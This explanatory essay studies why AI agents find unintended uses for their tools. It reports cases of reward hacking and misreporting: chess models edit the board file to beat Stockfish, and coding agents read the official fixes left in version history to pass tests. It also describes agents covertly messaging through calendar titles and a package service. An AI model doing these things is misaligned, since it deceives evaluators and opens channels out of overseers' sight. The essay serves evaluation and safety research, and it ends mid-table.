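# Predicting when AI agents will find unintended uses for their tools

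## What does it mean to repurpose a tool?

An AI agent repurposes a tool or action when it uses it for something other than its intended uses. An intended use is one that the tool's designer, or whoever is evaluating the agent, had in mind when granting the tool. People often repurpose things, for example by opening a parcel with a key or propping a door open with a chair. When an AI agent does the same, it gains an ability that nobody meant to give it. This is awkward for developers and evaluators, who tend to decide which tools an agent may have by thinking about what the tools are for.

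### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, an LLM can only write. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, such as a web search or a file editor, and the model writes a request to use one. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as new text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the goal or another stopping condition. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) summarizes this as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that agents work "with little to no human oversight", so there may be no person watching when an agent finds a new use for a tool.

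Many of these models are also trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-reward attempts. The rule scores only what its author thought to measure. If it doesn't score how the model reaches a result, training reinforces any method that scores well, whether or not the author planned it. AI players trained this way in a simulated game of hide-and-seek found uses for boxes and ramps that the game's designers had not foreseen.

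Agents act as well as write, so developers usually train and test them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and services an agent can use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. These sandboxes carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation, and restrict what code it can run and whether the effects reach the outside world. Even a strict sandbox tends to have openings that serve a purpose. For some tasks, OpenAI switched off internet access but left the agents connected to an internal service so that they could install software packages.

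A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do. The evaluator sets a task, gives the agent some tools and scores the result, often automatically. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns of feedback to solve complex problems, such as debugging software. The evaluator normally expects the agent to solve the task in a particular way, the planned route. A shortcut reaches the goal, or the score, in a way that bypasses the planned route.

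### Affordances

The vocabulary for unplanned uses comes from the psychology of perception. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface that is level, flat, extended and rigid affords support. But what a surface affords also depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal, and a seat at knee height for an adult is too high for a child.

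Gibson also held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone needs or notices it. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites someone to post a letter only when they have one to post. Gibson thought the postbox always affords posting, at least to letter-writers in a community with a postal system, and that a person's needs affect only whether they attend to it. One object can also have many affordances at once. The stone in his example can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models find new uses for household objects, likewise treats tools in terms of the actions they make possible, whatever their name or usual category. Its example is a key whose hard, sharp tip can open a sealed box.

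Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 and later regretted leaving out the qualifier "perceived". He wrote in *Affordances and Design* that designers care about the perceived affordance, the action a user believes to be possible. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, pointed out that a product's real and perceived affordances need not match. In an example of Gibson's, someone walks into a closed glass door after perceiving a way through that does not exist. Repurposing depends on the opposite mismatch, in which a real affordance goes unperceived until somebody tries it. Norman suspected that nobody knows all the affordances of even everyday objects.

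He also distinguishes physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from conventions, which only discourage it. A cursor cannot leave the screen, for example, but users who have learned to click on icons can still click anywhere. An intended use is a convention in this sense, so as a safeguard it only discourages other uses. Telling an agent what a tool is for does not change the tool's affordances, but removing a permission does. For this reason, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends using permissions to narrow the actions open to an AI system when its task requires some risky form of access.

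Writers on AI safety often use "affordance" to mean the access a system has. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. In the older sense, an affordance is something an object or tool makes it possible for a given agent to do, whether or not anyone intended it. The older sense suits repurposing better because an agent can use a single internet connection for many purposes.

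### Three sets of outcomes

Norman's mismatch becomes more precise with three sets of outcomes, for a given agent with given tools in a given environment:

- the intended set, *I*: outcomes the agent can reach by using its tools as intended;
- the reachable set, *R*: outcomes it can reach at all with those tools;
- the found set, *F*: outcomes it actually brings about over some number of attempts.

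Both *I* and *F* lie inside *R*. Repurposing lies in *F* \ *I*, the outcomes that the agent found but nobody planned. The larger set *R* \ *I* contains the agent's unintended capabilities, which are the outcomes it can bring about only through repurposing, including those it hasn't found yet. *I* \ *F* contains ordinary failures, the planned uses that the agent never managed.

Intermediate outcomes have to count too. An agent that looks up an answer it was supposed to work out ends with the same answer as an honest solver, so comparing final results would not reveal the lookup. But along the way the agent has read the published solution, which is an outcome that no intended use leads to.

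A patient designer can write down *I*. An evaluator can observe *F*, although another run may always add to it. Nobody observes *R* directly, and whether anyone could compute it beforehand is a separate problem. *R* also depends on the agent as much as on the tools. For example, a program that runs code is of very little use to a model that cannot write any.

### Two assistants and a calendar

Suppose a company runs two language-model agents as office assistants, one for the sales team and one for purchasing. Each has a tool that creates events on a shared calendar, with a title, a date and a start time, and another that reads existing events. The company wants meetings that do not clash. It has not given the assistants a tool for sending each other messages.

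The sales assistant needs a delivery date that only the purchasing assistant has. It creates a calendar event for six o'clock on Sunday morning with the title "Purchasing: when does order 212 arrive?" The purchasing assistant reads this title while looking for free slots and creates its own event, "Order 212 arrives on the 9th". The sales assistant reads that the next time it checks the calendar. The two agents have exchanged messages using only ordinary calendar operations.

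They could do so because messaging only requires a place where one agent can leave text and another can later read it. The designers thought of the calendar as a record of bookings, but it was also such a place. "Tuesday's meeting is booked" belongs to *I*. "Purchasing has received a question from sales" was in *R* from the day the company connected the second assistant, but it entered *F* only that morning. If only one assistant had been connected to the same calendar, the exchange would have been outside *R*.

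The company might instruct both assistants to use titles only for describing meetings. That is a convention, so the exchange stays in *R*. Or it might replace free titles with a fixed menu, a physical constraint that blocks the original exchange. The assistants could still communicate through start times. A day has 48 half-hour slots, so choosing one conveys log₂ 48, or about 5.6, bits, enough to pick out any of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The assistants would first need a shared code, which makes this far less likely to turn up in *F*, but it remains possible, so the menu shrinks *R* by less than it seems to. In 2026, OpenAI reported a similar real case, in which agents used its package-installing service as a message board.

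### Ingenuity, misuse and reward hacking

An assistant that finds a slot for eight people by moving two other meetings may have thought of something no human scheduler would, but it is still using the calendar for scheduling, which is an intended use. The line between intended and unintended uses is clearer when a tool's purpose is narrow. A tool that runs arbitrary code has hardly any stated purpose beyond that, and as NIST notes, it opens many unintended ways to solve a task. An evaluator could call nearly all of them intended, or nearly none. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators standardise what agents may and may not use in each benchmark. Writing this down before the test defines the boundary of *I*. Otherwise, evaluators decide partly in hindsight what counts as repurposing.

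In misuse, a person rather than the agent thinks of the new use. For example, an employee might tell the sales assistant to smuggle customer data out through calendar event titles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s category of malicious use covers any use of something, including an AI system, to intentionally cause harm. The calendar has the same affordance whether the employee or the agent thinks of exploiting it, so removing that affordance addresses both misuse and repurposing.

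Reward hacking is harder to separate from repurposing because the two overlap. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In an old example that OpenAI recalls, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. This was reward hacking without repurposing, since the agent used the controls and the targets as intended. In the calendar exchange, the assistants used the tool for an unplanned purpose but then did the job properly, so they repurposed it without reward hacking. Both happen when an agent with web search looks up the answer to a test problem, one of the forms of cheating that Hamin and Edelman found in their centre's records.

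| | Intended use of the tool | Repurposing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does what its developers wanted** | Moves two meetings to free a slot | Asks for a delivery date in an event title, then books the right day |
| **Agent scores well without doing it** | Books empty meetings because the score counts bookings | Looks up the published answer with a search tool meant for reading documentation |

*AI Safety* (2026) lists reward hacking among failures of the model and "excessive or poorly defined affordances" among failures of the surrounding system, and illustrates both with the same OpenAI incident. Separating these causes is useful because they have different remedies. A better scoring rule would stop the empty meetings but leave the message channel open, while restricting titles would close the channel but not stop the meetings.

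Neither idea depends on whether the agent understood that it was doing something unplanned. NIST likewise holds that cheating in an evaluation spoils the measurement because it departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue.

### Capability and propensity, skill and reach

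That willingness belongs under propensity: how often an agent does something it is able to do, under stated conditions. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast informally as what a system can do against what it tends to do. The two also behave differently as quantities. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and *a* sets its steepness. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot work for tendencies, where too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

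P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the limits of the band in which it helps, and *A* scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, and a reckless system and a very cautious one will both miss it. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This is good evidence for measuring both, but the tendencies they tested (a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge) have nothing to do with tools. Romero and colleagues extend the list to 28 tendencies, but do not include a tendency to repurpose.

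Propensity also changes with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that measurements of propensity become outdated in open environments, where an agent may meet any number of unknown counterparties. The less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more an evaluation has to rely on capability.

The capability to repurpose a tool can mean the ability to carry out a new use or the ability to come up with it, and an agent can have one without the other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Either calendar assistant would succeed if someone told it to write messages in event titles, but it might never think of doing so on its own. Elicitation, the effort evaluators make through prompts, tools, training or compute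 to bring out an agent's best performance, can make these abilities hard to tell apart. A prompt that mentions the titles tests only whether the agent can carry out the use, because the evaluator has already come up with it.

The rate at which a new use appears is therefore a product:

P(use) = P(comes up with it) × P(uses it, having come up with it)

Suppose the assistants exchange messages in 5 of 100 runs. They might think of it in 20 runs and go ahead in 5 of those, or think of it in only 5 and go ahead every time. The observed rate is the same, but in the second case a successor that is merely better at spotting uses could exchange messages much more often.

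Capability can also be divided into skill and reach. Skill is the ability to do a task by the planned route. Reach is everything an agent can bring about by any route with the tools it has, which is the set *R*. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there and use it. The sum is then within the model's reach despite its poor skill at addition. They call this a "reachable" capability, and distinguish it from a "contextual" one, which the system can exercise right now, and an "absolute" one, which it could exercise given some hypothetical set of resources. Extra resources expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. Their scheme doesn't consider intention, so it doesn't distinguish a calculator someone provided for sums from one the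 agent happened to find.

An evaluator should not count an answer the model got from the calculator when testing whether the model has learned arithmetic, but should count that answer when testing what the model could do in an office with a web browser.

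## What did simulated agents and evolved circuits do with the parts they had?

Comparing what an agent can do with what its designers planned is easiest when the designers have written every rule of its world, as they had in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents in an arena with movable boxes and ramps, and the agents used the boxes in a way the researchers had not expected. Engineers who evolved electronic circuits in the 1990s and early 2000s had already had similar surprises in the laboratory, where no set of written rules covers everything in the room.

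### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. Each episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. At each step after the preparation phase, the hiders score 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10. Touching a box or a ramp does not directly affect the reward.

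Each agent can combine three types of action. It can move by applying a force to itself along the floor or by turning. It can grab the nearest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and only its own team can then unlock it.

The agents started with no strategy and learned by self-play, in which both teams train against each other and so always face opponents of about equal skill. Once one team had a winning strategy, the other could recover its score only by finding a way to counter it, and six stages of play followed.

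| Stage | Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| Fort building | about 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter inside |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and climb in |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
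| Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before they build |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the OpenAI team. Forts and ramp-climbing therefore count as intended uses, even though nobody rewarded them directly. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no usable tool left. The seekers learned to surf after roughly another 270 million episodes of training.

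Box surfing works because the simulation applies an agent's force to its own body whether or not the agent is on the ground. A seeker standing on a box can therefore grab the box and push itself along, moving both. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against. The hiders lock ramps as a defence, but a locked ramp still has its slope, so a seeker can bring a box alongside and climb the ramp onto the box.

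A careful reader could have foreseen this from the game's rules for movement, grabbing and locking. Anyone who asked what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on could have worked out the answer on paper. Thinking of the question was harder, because experience with real crates suggests that nothing would happen. Predicting that the seekers would discover the technique, and when, would have been harder still. OpenAI wrote that the agents had built some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

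### What the agents needed in order to get there

Whether the later strategies appeared depended heavily on how the researchers trained the agents, including the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update of the agents' behaviour. With the default batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted, though they might have with longer training.

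The agents' progress also depended on the information given to a second network, which estimates during training how well each situation will turn out for an agent. Baker and colleagues normally gave this network a view of the whole arena, including objects the agent could not see. When they removed this view and kept the computing budget the same, the agents never got past ramp use.

Variety between games also affected how many stages appeared. With walls in random places, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and the boxes had a fixed number and shape. Without walls, teams of one to three agents went through four stages, and teams of one went through only two, in which the hiders carried boxes as shields while running away. Removing the walls and fixing the starting positions also left two stages. Baker and colleagues describe no change to the movement rule in these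 versions, so box surfing presumably remained in the reachable set *R* throughout, even though a researcher who tested only the arena without walls would not have seen it.

In a variant of the game, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and pen them in with boxes. The rules allowed this too, because they stopped the seekers from moving themselves during that phase but didn't stop the hiders from moving them.

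The researchers then varied a penalty for hiders that went near the outer wall. With no penalty, the trap appeared after about 35 billion samples. The hiders still found it with the penalty, but it took them 70 billion samples when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In that last version, the hiders stayed near the middle of the arena and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner.

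Other surprises came from the physics engine, the program that calculates how objects move and collide. Packt Hub, a publisher's technology site, repeats several from OpenAI's list. Hiders exploited the way the engine handles contact to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In versions with no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly. The running was predictable from the reward, since a hider far away behind a box stays hidden. To predict the ramp tricks, someone would have had to study how the engine behaves in unusual collisions, because a description of the game doesn't include the engine's flaws.

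### Circuits that used the room

A description of the parts leaves out more in a physical experiment than in a simulation. The circuits in these experiments came from evolutionary algorithms, which start with a population of random designs, score each one using a rule called the fitness function, and build the next generation from the better designs with some random changes. The population's scores rise over many generations, although no single design learns anything.

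Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells a user can rewire from a computer. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. This would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

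The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations of 50 designs. Thompson's equipment loaded every design onto the real chip and tested it for five seconds, so the experiment took two to three weeks. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

To find out how the evolved circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connecting path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but could not say which.

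The chip's designers meant its cells for digital logic. Each cell is a small group of transistors, and engineers follow strict rules to keep those transistors fully on or fully off. "Evolution does not 'know' that this was the intention," Thompson wrote. The circuit relied on how the transistors behaved when connected in ways a digital designer would avoid.

Thompson foresaw that the circuit would draw on the chip's physical properties, and he ran the experiment on a real chip so that it could. He could not have predicted which cells would interact, or how, because a circuit diagram doesn't show such interactions. He also discovered one shortcut only by running the experiment. A circuit that simply connected the input to the output earned some score, because of small frequency-dependent effects in the measurement, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the fitness function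 so that this design scored zero. The final circuit still depended partly on the test conditions. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved but began to falter outside it. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter later set out to reproduce experiments of this type, and also tested how well their evolved circuits coped with changes in temperature and position.

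In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described circuits that drew on something outside the chip altogether. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, at 25 kHz. He gave the algorithm ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and no capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's timing. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to select. He therefore gave credit for the strength of the output even when the output was noise:

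fitness = *a* + *k* · (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) · (*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|) if *f* > 60 Hz, and *a* otherwise

Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* its average frequency, *f*ₜ the target frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio is between the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds, so it is close to 1 for a steady signal.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks, meant to carry current between components, served as an aerial. An open switch, meant to make or break connections, gave the circuit the very high input resistance it needed to pick up such a faint signal.

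The formula has no term for a signal's source. A careful reader could have noticed this, and Layzell partly did, since the 60 Hz threshold was there to exclude 50 Hz hum from the British mains supply. He might then have listed other stray signals, and radio would be an obvious one. From such a list, he could have predicted that some circuit might output an outside signal instead of generating its own. He could not have predicted the aerial this way, because that required knowing how the board's tracks and open switches behave at radio frequencies.

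Other cases from the same laboratory were harder to predict, because the circuits depended on objects that no circuit specification would have mentioned. Some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe them, because current was flowing through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers include only the influences that seem relevant and nobody would have thought to include radio waves. They argued that a device can develop a new kind of sensor if it operates in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many features of their surroundings. Box surfing appeared in a simulation, but it fits this argument because it required only the rules the programmers had written.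 The code fixed *R* for the hide-and-seek agents, whether or not anyone had worked it out, but no document fixed *R* for Layzell's circuits.

### Arms, boards and test files

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of this kind from the researchers who witnessed them. It presents 32 of 90 submissions, chosen as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show what can happen but not how often.

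An evolutionary algorithm was searching for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to do no more than push the box around clumsily. The algorithm found movements that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers open, after which they held it firmly. The researchers had removed the arm's control over its fingers, but the fingers could still move if something pushed them, as trying to prise them apart by hand would have shown. The hiders' locked ramps had the same weakness, since both measures blocked the usual way of reaching an outcome but left another open.

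Another took place in 1997 at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could name squares an enormous distance away, and it won many games by doing so immediately. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The rules were a strong hint that this could happen, since an infinite board does not fit into a finite memory. But whether the move would win depended on how the other students had written their programs, which the rules did not specify.

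The third story is the easiest to foresee. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring program, with nothing left to compare against, gave perfect marks to that candidate and its peers. This was both reward hacking and repurposing. Comparing the files that candidates could alter with the files that the score depended on would have exposed the shortcut before the first run. GenProg also hacked its reward without repurposing anything when it was repairing a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

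Lehman and colleagues warn against reading such stories with hindsight, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. The warning applies to every judgement here about what a careful reader could have foreseen. The rule that made box surfing possible is easy to pick out once one knows about box surfing, but a reader looking beforehand would have had a great many combinations of rules to check, most of which allow no unintended use.

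Predictions made in advance are better evidence, and the experiments contain a few. Thompson expected evolution to use the physical behaviour of the silicon, Layzell guarded against mains hum, and the OpenAI team predicted that hiders would build forts. Each was right about this but missed something else in the same experiment. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although results still surprise them.

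### Many trials and one run

These discoveries took much trial and error, whereas a language-model agent may attempt its task only once. If a new use has a probability *p* of turning up in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A use with a one-in-a-million probability would almost never appear in a single attempt but would almost certainly appear in 380 million. Training attempts are not independent, since each success makes the next more likely, but a very long search can still find uses that a single attempt would miss. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist, raised a related doubt in Quanta Magazine, where he distinguished the aim of evolving agents for one niche from that of solving unfamiliar problems on the spot.

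Results from the hide-and-seek agents support that doubt, because the agents' use of boxes was closely tied to the game in which they had learned it. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents some further training on five new tasks with the same kinds of object, such as counting boxes or building a shelter around a cylinder. The agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three tasks. On shelter building, which they had practised for hundreds of millions of episodes, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from nothing.

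The objection is right about rates, because nobody can turn 380 million episodes into an estimate of how often a language model will repurpose a calendar or a search tool. But those episodes took place during training, which the objection doesn't account for. A seeker that has finished training can surf in its next game without another 380 million episodes. A language model also starts its single run after long training, much of it on human writing about what people do with objects and software. The number of trials it needs in a new setting depends on how much of that knowledge applies.

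*AgentGarten* (2026) repeated hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained model that saw the arena through generated video and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its failures and wrote notes for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, within about 20 games, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10, within about 50. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million games to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps.

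*AgentGarten* cautions that this is not a direct comparison of efficiency, because the earlier agents had to learn how objects move from scratch, while a pretrained model already has abstract knowledge of ramps and walls. Shelters and ramps are also the uses that OpenAI's team had expected, so the result shows how fast a model can apply a familiar idea, but is much weaker evidence of how fast it would find an unfamiliar one like box surfing. The model's training data may have included both strategies, since descriptions of the 2019 experiment had been public for seven years.

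Evolutionary search and language models are now also used together, which makes the contrast less sharp. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, a language model proposes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model makes informed edits that follow the logic of the parent program, whereas older algorithms changed it at random. As a result, far fewer of the proposed programs are unworkable.

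Even a small search of this type can expose a gap in the scoring. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote 50 rules for managing a cache, where a computer keeps recently used data for quick access. The best rules appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, but part of that gain was false because the rules under-reported how much extra data they kept about each stored object. The researchers found the same fault in all 50 rules, so the model did not need a long search to produce it. This is weaker evidence of ingenuity, since the model may simply have got the figure wrong and benefited from a scoring program that did not check it.

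*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compares evolutionary search with a language model, which can take tens of thousands of calls to the model, with independent sampling, in which the model makes separate attempts without building on earlier ones. Independent sampling can often match the search's results with a fraction of the generated text. Where that holds, the model could already produce the solutions, and the long search was one way to get them. The tasks came from mathematics and the optimisation of computer systems, where a program can score every attempt, so the finding may not extend to office work.

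Finally, "acting once" describes a single agent better than it describes a deployed model, which may run in thousands of copies for months. Suppose each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular new use for a tool. An evaluator who makes 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100,000 runs in ordinary use would produce it about ten times.

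## What have language-model agents done with search, code and package tools?

Real rates of repurposing can be far higher than one in 10,000. In a chess experiment, OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. In a web-search test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 0.87% of the problems with material from the test itself. The situations differ too much to compare these rates directly, since each rate depends on what the tool was for, what the agent got out of it and what the evaluators had expected.

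### Chess through a command line

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, asked language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. According to Fortune (2025), the models played black and entered their moves through a shell, a command line that can also run programs and open or change files. Each model also had a text box where it could write out its reasoning before moving, which the researchers could read.

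The models were supposed to enter legal moves until the game ended, which against Stockfish meant losing. TIME reports that in one losing position o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where each piece stood, giving itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers had neither expected nor asked for this. Some models cheated another way, by running Stockfish themselves and copying its moves.

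Palisade instructed the model to beat a powerful chess engine. The model entered its moves through a shell that could also write to files, so the edited board was in the reachable set *R* from the first move. Only an unstated convention limited the shell to entering moves. The same model would have lost on an ordinary chess website, which accepts only moves. Editing the board was reward hacking as well as repurposing, because the model obtained a win without playing winning chess.

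The figures TIME published in February 2025 came from hundreds of trials with each model. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the latest version of Palisade's paper, dated August 2025. In that version, o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The newer o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

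These percentages are rough. With only 123 runs, sampling error alone means o1-preview's true rate could be between about 28% and 44%. Ward notes that the judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them, and that all the results come from a single task. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without announcing it, so the same test might give different results later. o1-preview hacked more often in preliminary tests, but the rate fell before the main trials. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's restrictions.

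Zeros in the results are hard to interpret too. The released version of o1 and the smaller o3-mini made no attempts to cheat, but their runs also failed unusually often for technical reasons, so the models may have avoided cheating or just not got far enough to try. R1's low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model became so popular during the study that its service was unstable, and Palisade could not give it as much time to think as o1-preview had.

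Two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not tamper with the board until the researchers changed the prompt. Accounts of the new prompt differ. The Decoder reports that the researchers specifically suggested hacking, while Ward describes a prompt that emphasized the opponent's strength. Hacking after a suggestion shows only that the models could and would carry out the idea, whereas a warning about a strong opponent leaves them to come up with it themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked on the default prompt, even though Palisade had switched off its reasoning mode.

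Palisade was surprised when o1-preview first edited the board. By the time Palisade tested o3 and got the 88% figure, it already knew about the trick and was measuring how often models used it.

### A project's version history

A command line can also offer shortcuts in ordinary programming work. Programmers often use one to read a project's version history, a record of every saved change. Each entry, called a commit, contains the change and usually a note explaining it. The history can show when a fault first appeared and why somebody wrote a puzzling line, so a coding agent has good reasons to read it.

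OpenAI describes how models are meant to solve SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works.

To prepare a bug-fixing problem, evaluators usually copy the whole project, including its history, and reset the copy to its state just before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this does not delete the later commits. Unless the evaluators remove them separately, the official fix remains in the folder where the agent is working.

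*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, treats reading an older commit to find out what broke as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the fix. It requires evidence for a leak: what the agent retrieved must have been newer than the starting point, concerned the same bug and influenced the answer. The agent may use the same command in both cases, so telling them apart depends on the contents of the commit history, not on any tool setting.

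The SWE-bench team had written code to hide the later commits, which contained the fixes, and believed that it worked. In 2025, people discovered that agents were still finding and reading the fixes. The team corrected the test and said that the problem had affected a small fraction of runs and seemed to involve only recent models. That fraction was an estimate, because nobody could yet check all the existing runs automatically.

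The same leak turned up in other tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports it in SWE-Bench Pro, a later test built around longer changes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found it in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, because the preparation code had removed later commits only from Python projects. Some of the task descriptions also contained the reference numbers of the fixes, which made the right commits easy to find. Evaluators had known about this use of the history for months, but the leak remained in the projects their clean-up missed.

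Removing the leaks gives one measure of how much they helped. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compares eight models on the 300 Multilingual problems before and after deleting the later commits, and none scored higher afterwards. Jain, working for the coding-tool company Cursor, went further in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, replacing the whole history with a single commit and blocking web access except to a list of sites for installing software packages.

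| Test and source | What the evaluators removed | Model | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Later commits | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| | | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |
| | | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 |
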